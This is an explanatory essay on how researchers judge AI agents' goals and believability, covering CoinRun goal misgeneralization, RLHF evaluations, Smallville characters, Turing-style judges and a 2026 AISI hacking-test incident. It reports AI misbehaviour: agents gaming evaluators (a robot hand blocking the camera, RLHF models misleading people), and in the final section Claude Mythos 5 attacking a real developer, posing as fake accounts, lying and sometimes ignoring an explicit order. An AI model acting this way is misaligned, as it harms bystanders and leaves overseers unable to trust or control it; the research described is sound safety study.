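Wardrip-Fruin contrasts both programs with *SimCity*, a 1989 city-building game whose players gradually learn how the system works by playing. If part of the city empties out, a player can build a road there and see whether people come back. Tale-Spin allowed no such experiments, and literary critics who judged it by its stories treated it almost as a joke. Wardrip-Fruin learned from Meehan's own account of the program what George had been considering.

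## Agents that only looked as if they were doing the task

When two goals lead to the same behavior, neither training nor observation can tell them apart. An agent rewarded for that behavior may finish training with the wrong goal, and nobody will notice until the goals call for different actions. Other agents have looked successful because their judges couldn't see enough of the task, or because training had rewarded the agents for getting the judges' approval.

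### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned a reward only for touching the coin, which was always at the far right end. To anyone watching, the agent seemed to be going for the coin.

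The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random but reachable places. It still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it usually ran past the coin, collecting it only by chance. A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. The researchers use "goal" in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance.

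Koch and colleagues published their failure rates only as a chart. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and gave figures. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, while a program that just kept running and jumping to the right got it in 55.50 percent. With so many levels, the gap of 3.6 points isn't chance. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also found the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The agent's score is misleading without the simple program's score for comparison, much as a bot's humanness score is misleading without a human baseline.

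In another level, the trained agent stayed on the left, near some monsters. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that it was "too afraid to go near the monsters", then asked readers in a footnote to pardon the anthropomorphism.

### A wall the agent could run through

"Get to the end of the level" describes the agent's behavior better than "get the coin", but a further test showed that it was also wrong. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Koch and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Based on these estimates, the agent should have been heading for the end wall.

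The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had apparently learned only to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall and the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. In the training levels, an agent with any of these three goals would behave the same way. Moving the coin ruled it out as the actor's goal, but ruling out the wall required making it permeable.

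Always moving right could be a habit rather than a goal. Koch and colleagues tried to measure the difference on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated how well a path fit an agent heading for some square, and how well it fit a "device" that reacts by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. Paths to the goal and to its former location each had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's, while aimless wandering had a probability of 0.07. The calculation can therefore distinguish having the wrong goal from having no goal, at least in this test. But the researchers had built the paths to match these descriptions, and they say the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

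### Yellow star or red gem

In another experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Training hadn't established whether color or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake by the standard of the training reward. The agent chose the yellow star in 89 percent of 102 runs, according to the paper's later version.

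*Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* describes a follow-up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. These agents detected the goal through one of the color channels that make up a digital image, and which channel they used was arbitrary, so they may not care about color as such. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, could produce an agent with a different preference. A designer who carefully tests one agent may therefore learn little about another trained the same way.

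Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns across 108 agents. They trained each agent to find a particular colored shape, then trained most of them again with a different goal. They then tested each agent on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, for a total of about 3 million runs. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that no agent had encountered in training.

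The agents chose between two objects fairly consistently, though nothing in training had taught them how to choose. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of the result with the yellow star. Agents often kept their first-round preferences through the second round, even when the second goal had a different color and shape.

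Someone who watched only the second round couldn't explain those leftover preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked well even for kinds of training they hadn't used to fit it. In these small mazes, a record of what the agent was rewarded for, and in what order, provides useful evidence about its goals that watching the agent doesn't.

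### Training levels that tell goals apart

The coin was always at the right-hand end of the original CoinRun levels, so the obvious remedy is to add some levels where it is elsewhere. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. With even 2 percent, the share of runs in which the agent skipped the coin and went to the end fell by about two thirds, and larger percentages reduced it further.

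*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the original failure and a different fix. When the training coins could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were, including places where none had appeared in training.

A few such levels may not be enough in other games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching some cheese, usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in one level out of 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner misses at most one reward in 100. Training that stops once the mouse is within 1 percent of the best possible score may therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

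Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this argument and then tested it in three environments. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals called for different behavior in about 10 percent of the levels. In the third environment, 1 percent was enough.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

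A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, because it scores 0 where it could have scored close to 1. A program that keeps selecting levels with high regret will therefore give the mouse more and more of these levels until it goes for the cheese. This has an advantage over the permeable wall, which somebody had to think of first, because the designers don't have to guess what the wrong goal is.

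In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method in the study worked when 1 percent of levels separated the goals. The strongest method worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated them, but it was given the best possible score for every level, which designers rarely know. A version that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training in a more complicated maze with keys and chests. The program also has to find or create a level that separates the goals, and the reward in that level has to be correct.

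Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose the goal instead. Their program compared the training levels with images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two possible goals. The person looked at a picture illustrating each goal and chose the coin. After more training toward that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, up from 59.13 percent. Settling an ambiguity this way takes little human effort once a program has found it. But the method for finding it is proprietary, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

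Another option is to read the agent's rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents that are decision trees, which choose each move through a series of yes-or-no questions. In one of its tests, the goal was always in the top right corner during training. A reader can check whether any of the tree's questions depend on where the goal is, without designing a test that moves it. But this works only if the tree is small enough to read, and most current agents are large neural networks.

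None of these remedies changes the basic problem, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally. If the training environment can't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

### A hand between the camera and the object

In CoinRun, the designers could write down what they wanted as a reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a method for tasks that are easier to recognize than to define, such as a backflip. It trains an agent on people's judgments in a loop:

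1. The agent acts, at first at random, and the system records what it does.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. The person can also call them equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behavior a score.
4. The agent practices by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward. The system then picks new clips for the person to compare, preferring pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

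If A and B are the total scores of two clips, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. (The full method also allows for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random.)

People usually answered within three to five seconds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices that took a person less than an hour to make.

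The agent's reward in this loop depends on what people are likely to prefer on the screen, not on whether it does the task. In an example from OpenAI, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

The training loop can produce this result without the agent planning to deceive anyone or having any information about the people watching it, although OpenAI describes such agents as tricking the evaluators. Presumably the hand sometimes covered the object by chance, and people preferred those clips. The reward model would then have given high scores to similar pictures, and the agent would have learned to produce them more often.

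The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. Collecting more judgments from the original picture would probably not have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training keeps an agent from exploiting errors in the reward model. But here the reward model probably predicted people's choices correctly, and those choices were mistaken because people misjudged where the hand was.

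### Wrong answers that people accepted

Language model developers later adopted this kind of training under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

One of the two tasks was reading comprehension. A model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators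 earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

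| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models gave hardly any more correct answers after RLHF. In programming, the evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 points and their mistaken verdicts by 14.4, so nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If the evaluators had just become more generous, they would have accepted more of the correct programs as well. In the terms used for believability tests, they lost sensitivity, and a change in response bias can't explain the result.

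The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes either. These programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the one written before passed 58.3 percent, but the evaluator's tests found a fault in the better program and none in the worse one. In the reading task, the models after RLHF invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less often.

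Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognizing bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

### An objection from 2026

Researchers now dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious flaws in the training for the reading task. The code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. The paper estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was.

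In these conditions, a model could gain little by answering correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98 percent of the time. They then switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas the original study had found no improvement.

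*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that cutting long texts is common in RLHF, and that withholding the story imitated people who have no time to check long documents. The second argument is weak because someone with three minutes can at least search the story for a key sentence, as the study's evaluators could, but a reward model without the story can't.

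The missing text can't be the whole reason that the reward originally rose while accuracy fell, although Chandna and colleagues say it is in their critique. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern didn't come back. The choice of model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered too.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three models. The evaluators in 2024 did accept more wrong answers, so that finding stands for the models they saw, but the critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF leads to this result. It weakens the programming result less. The original study's code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat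 surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Why the failures need different remedies

The judges could already see everything that mattered in CoinRun, so they needed a level with the coin somewhere else, and white lines wouldn't have helped. With the simulated hand, they needed a better view of the same scene, because the hand could have covered the object even if it had been moved.

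In the programming task, the evaluators could see the whole program and run it, but people check programs with simple tests, which training had rewarded the programs for passing. A judge with limited time will always make some mistakes. Training an agent on that judge's approval, or on a close imitation of it, makes the agent produce more of whatever leads to those mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often.

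The reading task combined two of these problems. Training rewarded convincing arguments, and the reward model that scored them had no access to the story. The hand example also combined two, since the flat picture made the mistake possible and training on people's choices reinforced it.

The agent's reward can help distinguish the failures. Koch and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with, so designers who move the coin and keep measuring the reward will see it drop. When training rewards approval, the reward can keep rising while the task remains undone, so designers need a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge's impression. For the hand, they could check whether the fingers are touching the object. For the programs, Wen and colleagues used an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who had no time limit.

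## Judging the believability of language-model characters

Researchers have judged language-model characters largely by their answers to questions about their behavior. Judges in the BotPrize couldn't ask a bot why it had stopped in a corridor, because Hingston had switched off the chat.

### A town of 25 characters

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) created Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters that resembles the life-simulation game *The Sims*. They used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for every character because GPT-4 was available to developers by invitation only. Each character began with a one-paragraph description of their job and relationships. At each step, the model wrote a sentence about what the character was doing, such as making espresso for a customer, and the game turned it into movement.

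The model couldn't take in a character's whole history at once, so the program had to select from it. It recorded everything the character perceived as short sentences, for example that the refrigerator was empty. When the character had to act or speak, it gave each record a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scored each record on recency, importance and relevance, and scaled each part to run from 0 to 1. Recency fell by 0.5 percent for every game hour since the program had last used the record. The language model rated the event's importance from 1 to 10, with 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone out. Relevance measured how close the record was in meaning to the current situation. The model then received the highest-scoring records that fit in its context window.

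In a second process, called reflection, the model drew general conclusions from these records. Two or three times a day, the program gave the model the latest 100 records, had it suggest three questions that could be answered from them, and retrieved records relevant to each question. The model then wrote its conclusions and cited the records that supported them. Without reflection, a student character called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the dorm neighbor he passed most often, but with reflection he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

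Planning kept each character's day coherent. When the model chose a sensible action for each moment without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The program therefore had the model outline the day in five to eight parts, then split these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It stored the plans with the character's memories and rewrote the rest of the day's plan if the character reacted to something unexpected.

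The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding it at her cafe. Over two game days, word reached 12 other characters, and five of them came. The researchers caution that words like "going" and "deciding" are shorthand when applied to the characters. They were aiming for believable characters, and they compare theirs to Disney's.

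### Interviews with the characters

To measure believability, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to events such as a burning breakfast, and their opinions of others. They recruited 100 raters online. Each rater watched a replay of one character's life, could read everything in its memory, and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable.

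Four sets came from versions of the program with different access to the character's memory, and people wrote the fifth. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players. The last column below is calculated from those ratings, assuming TrueSkill's standard settings.

| Source of the answers | Rating | Chance that the full system ranks higher |
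|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | – |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 93% |

Every difference was significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom versions as eight standard deviations. Their standard deviation measures uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more people vote, rather than how much raters' opinions varied, so the gap doesn't mean that the full system almost never lost.

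The human answers came from 25 online workers, one for each character. Each worker watched the replay, looked through the character's memory and answered in its voice. The first author checked one answer from each worker to see whether it was coherent and in the character's voice, and had other workers redo four sets of answers.

The full system therefore beat strangers improvising a part. The program could search the character's records for every question, while the workers had to look through two days of notes the program had written. An actor who had studied the role might have done much better. Park and colleagues say they wanted only a check on basic competence, not a measure of the best people can do. The raters also never had to say which answers a human had written, so the study has no humanness score and doesn't show that the characters seemed more human than people.

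### Errors that appeared in the town

The interviews revealed some mistakes. One character, Tom, could say what he intended to discuss at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party. Another, Yuriko, said that her neighbor Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, presumably because the language model's training data covered the 18th-century economist of the same name.

Park and colleagues found other errors only when they followed the characters around town. As characters learned about more places, some started going to the bar for lunch, although the designers had intended it for later in the day. Some walked into a one-person dorm bathroom while someone else was using it, apparently because most dorm bathrooms have room for several people. A few entered shops after closing time. These characters might still have given sensible answers to questions about the same places.

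The characters were also too agreeable. Other characters suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she rarely said no, though neither suited her. Eventually she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. That answer is believable on its own, and only someone who knew her original personality would notice the change.

The study by Park and colleagues is now dated. Simulating two days took several days and cost thousands of dollars, and they attributed the characters' stiff politeness to how developers had trained the model. Newer models may not make these mistakes, but an interview still can't show how a character behaves outside the interview.

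### Checking answers against a profile

Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, used an answer key instead of raters. They wrote profiles of 65 characters from four television series, including *The Simpsons* and *Breaking Bad*. The profiles averaged about 3,300 tokens, compared with about 200 for a character in Smallville. Ten language models played the characters and answered multiple-choice questions from a set of 8,400. For some questions, the correct answer was that the profile didn't contain enough information.

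GPT-4 did best, with a score of 0.77. It answered almost every question correctly when the profile contained the answer. But when the profile didn't cover a question about a relationship, GPT-4 recognized this only 6 percent of the time and otherwise chose an invented answer.

Xiao and colleagues count such inventions as damage to believability, but their own example doesn't clearly support this. GPT-3.5, playing Homer Simpson, said that he was Christian, which his profile didn't mention. They suggest that the model inferred this from his ethnicity. But Homer goes to church in the series, so the answer may have come from training data about the show. If Homer had replied that there wasn't enough information to state his religion, the reply would have matched the answer key but wouldn't have been believable.

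They also tested whether a model stayed equally accurate when they changed one detail, such as a character's age. They divided the standard deviation of its scores across the versions by the average score, so a lower ratio meant a more robust model. By this measure, a small model with a ratio of 0.46 looked more robust than a larger one with 0.62, because the small model was about equally poor at every age.

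*SimBench* (2025) compares models with real people instead of a profile. It tested how well 45 models reproduce the responses of groups of people in 20 datasets, and even the best models had limited ability. It also found that the usual training to make models behave well conflicts with reproducing the diversity of human opinion. But a model could match a group's overall answers without being able to play any one member convincingly.

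### A judge that joins the family

A transcript can't show how a character handles insults if nobody insults it during the run. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore had the judge, a language model, play one member of a simulated family of five and test the others on 32 criteria written by people.

For each criterion, the judge looks up who is nearby and what has happened recently. It then plans a situation and creates it by talking and acting as any character can. For example, it may ask a relative to fetch a coffee, then record the reply and whether the relative goes for the coffee. The judge passes or fails the character, or tries a different approach if the evidence isn't sufficient.

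Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two others that used the same language model but had only the logs of ordinary runs. One read the logs once, and the other could search them.

| Judge | Gave a verdict | Agreed with human labels | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | 56% | 33% | 12 of 144 |
| Searches the log | 54% | 40% | 46 of 144 |
| Creates situations | 92% | 70% | 87 of 144 |

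The agreement scores understate how well the log readers judged, because "insufficient evidence" counted as a wrong answer. A judge that failed every character on every criterion would have scored 56 percent, well ahead of both log readers. When the searching judge gave a verdict, it agreed with people at least two thirds of the time, roughly as often as the judge that created situations. The advantage of creating situations came almost entirely from having evidence to judge, as Ryu and colleagues also conclude. It was largest for conflicts, where agreement rose from 17 to 96 percent.

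Even the new judge, which created situations to test characters, agreed with people only a third of the time on questions of memory, because the evidence was scattered through a long history. An active judge can also give the answer away, for example by reminding a character about an exam before asking whether the character remembers it. Ryu and colleagues' system rejects questions that hint at the desired answer, and watching what a character does afterwards gives some further protection.

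### Can a language model tell who is human?

Language models can also do the judge's original job of telling people from programs. Like the classifiers trained on game recordings, they need little enough compute to be used throughout training. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model judge to train a small model to write what a particular person would say next to an AI assistant or in a Reddit discussion.

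The judge saw the person's earlier messages, the real reply and a generated one. It gave a score *s* from 1, if the real reply seemed much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the generated one did. The small model's reward was

*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

so it gained nothing extra for scores above 5. Wang and colleagues added this limit because, in early trials, the model had learned to write replies that the judge found substantially more human than the real ones. At the BotPrize, outscoring people made headlines, but here the designers treated it as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge.

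They then had 360 people choose between real and generated replies. The table shows how often people picked the real one. Each cell is based on 600 choices and has a margin of error of about 5 points.

| How the small model was trained | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| On real replies only | 51% | 59% |
| Then rewarded for similar content | 50% | 48% |
| Then rewarded for fooling the judge | 43% | 50% |

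People were mostly guessing. For chat replies from the model trained to fool the judge, they were wrong more often than right.

Wang and colleagues also compared people's judgments with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different language model from the one that had judged during training. Claude was generally more accurate, but it did about as well as people on those same chat replies. Wang and colleagues calculated both accuracies from majority votes and published them only as bars in a chart. The human percentages above count each choice separately, so they aren't the accuracies in the chart. The nearest published number for Claude is its average score for those chat replies, about 4.3 out of 7, which slightly favors the generated ones.

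Several features of the comparison favored Claude. It could give a score of 4 when undecided, and Wang and colleagues left those cases out, while people always had to choose. Claude got several pages of criteria and penalties, while people got a short explanation. People also had to read almost 1,700 words for each Reddit question. With only 50 target users in each setting, either accuracy could be off by as much as 14 points.

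Other researchers have found the opposite. In the transcript study by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, language models were significantly worse than people at the same judgments. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), people and language models chatted in anonymous groups of four for three minutes, then each said who in the group was human. People were 72.1 percent accurate and the models 46.9 percent, largely because the models called too many participants human.

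The accuracy of 72.1 percent is about what someone would have scored by calling every participant an AI. The article describes the scoring in two ways, and the numbers fit the one that counts each participant separately. People identified 66 percent of the humans, and half of the participants they called human were human. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 28 percent of the participants were human. People still showed some skill, because they called only about 25 percent of the models human, compared with 66 percent of the humans. This gives a sensitivity of 1.1, not far below that of the first BotPrize judges.

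Only 17 people took part, and the models were small. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's and contained about half as many spelling mistakes. Better instructions might remove both differences. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes Turing tests in which models did much worse when researchers hadn't told them to adopt a persona. The two studies from 2026 therefore don't really conflict, because a strong model with detailed instructions may fool hurried readers of long texts even if small models lose to people in a quick group chat.

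Human judges are often wrong. *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, reports a larger test in which 214 people judged texts from ten genres and were right about 59 percent of the time. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real users of coding programs with simulated ones and were right 54 percent of the time, which could be chance. Four judges are too few to establish that other people would be fooled.

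### Are stated plans evidence of what a character will do?

One interview question in Smallville was what a character would be doing at ten the next morning. In the full system, the answer can be good evidence of what the character will do, because the program can draw on the same stored plan when it answers and when it chooses an action. But the raters ranked answers by believability, and a language model can write a believable answer without any plan. The version without access to plans or reflections still outranked the human workers across the whole interview.

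The party shows that a character's stated interest can be a weak predictor of whether it will attend. Saying yes tells us little when a character agrees to nearly everything. Of the seven invited characters who stayed away, three mentioned conflicts, such as work on an upcoming show, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. If the five who came would also have expressed interest, then nine of the 12 invited characters would have sounded interested, and five of those nine, or 56 percent, came. Without asking anyone, we could have predicted 42 percent, the share of all invited characters who came.

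Statements that sound candid can mislead in the same way. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had language models judge whether they were talking to a copy of themselves or to an imitator. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was imitating Claude, whether it was putting on an act. Gemini admitted to performing, which was true in a sense but also part of the imitation. Claude replied that it would expect such an admission from a Claude model, and wrongly judged Gemini to be a copy of itself.

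In a simulated town, researchers can check a character's statements against its records. When characters said they knew about the party, Park and colleagues looked for the conversation in which each had heard of it, and found one every time. To test a stated plan, researchers could delete it from the character's memory and ask again. If the answer stayed the same, it probably hadn't come from the plan. They would also have to let the simulation continue to see whether the character followed the plan, since the program can rewrite it at any moment. In Ryu and colleagues' simulated family, a character might agree to fetch a coffee and then do something unrelated, or bring the coffee without having agreed to.

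## Judging intent in AI agents that act on their own

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Mythos 5, offers it by invitation for defensive security work. The AI agent being tested picked a developer who had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code to the developer's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval, but the developer refused it.

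UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this the most severe case in a larger incident. The investigators had far more evidence than a BotPrize judge. They could read all of the agent's actions and written reasoning, rerun the scene with changes, and ask the model questions.

### A hacking exercise that reached a stranger

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally available models were off. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI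 Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across all the models tested and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

AISI accepted some of the blame. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had mistakenly set up the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive ideas. AISI also hadn't realized that models with alignment training needed an instruction not to manipulate people. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the models' internet access and the missing safeguards.

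These conditions explain how the attack was possible, but not why Mythos 5 took the opportunity so much more often than other models when AISI later gave them similar exercises.

### What the transcript suggested

Mythos 5's own record at first seems to support an innocent reading. The agent called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. That assumption isn't absurd in a test built around a simulated network, and an agent acting on it needn't be willing to hurt anybody. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI still didn't know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

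The fake accounts are harder to excuse, since an agent that poses as several people is trying to mislead whoever reads the messages. Semafor also reports that the agent told people the malicious code was an innocent mistake, and notes that under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But some security exercises include deception, as when a company hires testers to send trick emails to its own staff. The transcript is strong evidence that the agent meant to mislead someone, but much weaker evidence that it was willing to harm a real person.

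The agent's notes made the innocent reading look better supported than it was. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. Mythos 5's summary recorded a guess as fact when it described real people as "personas", and every later step started from this description.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

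The summaries also allowed a counterfactual replay. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced the wording that cast people as characters, and added up to 16 corrections. One stated that the accounts lay outside the exercise's authorized targets, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people. The agent continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

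The corrections made no difference. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared an attack, so the true rate is unlikely to be below about 89 percent. If it had attacked only because it took the developer for a character, the corrections should have stopped it.

The researchers then added a section under a heading that ordered the agent not to attack. In it, they repeated that the developers were real and told the agent to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. That is alarming given an explicit order, but its compliance in the other 22 runs is better evidence of its intent. An agent trying to harm this developer would probably have disobeyed more often, while one that avoids harming real people would have stopped after the earlier corrections. The results best fit an agent that pursues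 the flag by any means it hasn't been explicitly told not to use.

The replays don't show that Mythos 5 would have started the attack if it had had all this information. The edited summary still included the agent's ranked list of next steps, which led toward the attack, so the corrections conflicted with a plan already under way. The order not to attack was also in an unusual place. As Järviniemi and colleagues note, such limits would often come from the developer or user, and the agent might have followed the order more reliably if it had come from one of them.

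A more basic worry is that everything in the replays was simulated, so a model that recognized this could attack knowing it would hurt no one. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 9 percent of the runs that its results might be simulated, and its attack rate was 100 percent. Recognizing the simulation can't account for that rate unless the model usually did so without writing it down.

### The right answer and the wrong action

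At the same point in the task, the researchers asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person. With about four corrections in the summary, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. These answers became more common with more corrections, but the attack rate stayed the same. When nobody asked, the model attacked on the basis of the same notes that let it work out, when questioned, that the attack was wrong.

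Interviews with the characters in Smallville had a similar weakness, since a believable answer might have little to do with what the character did next. In this case, the answers were correct as well as believable, but they still didn't predict the action.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said that doing so would harm a real person. They were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

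Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the details of Anthropic's training needed to test this. If they are right, the failure would resemble the one in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels.

The researchers also repeated the questions after every turn in the 25 runs with all the corrections. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the developer was simulated and that attacking would help it find the flag. To check whether it had come across evidence for this, the researchers had Opus 5 read the results of the agent's actions, without its reasoning, and judge whether they linked the developer to the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence in 6 and evidence for a link in 1.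 It isn't an ideal judge, because it had made some of the same mistakes about the developer. But if its judgments were roughly right, Mythos 5's answers were moving away from the evidence and toward whatever would justify the attack. A supervisor may get a worse answer by asking such a question late in a task than by asking it early.

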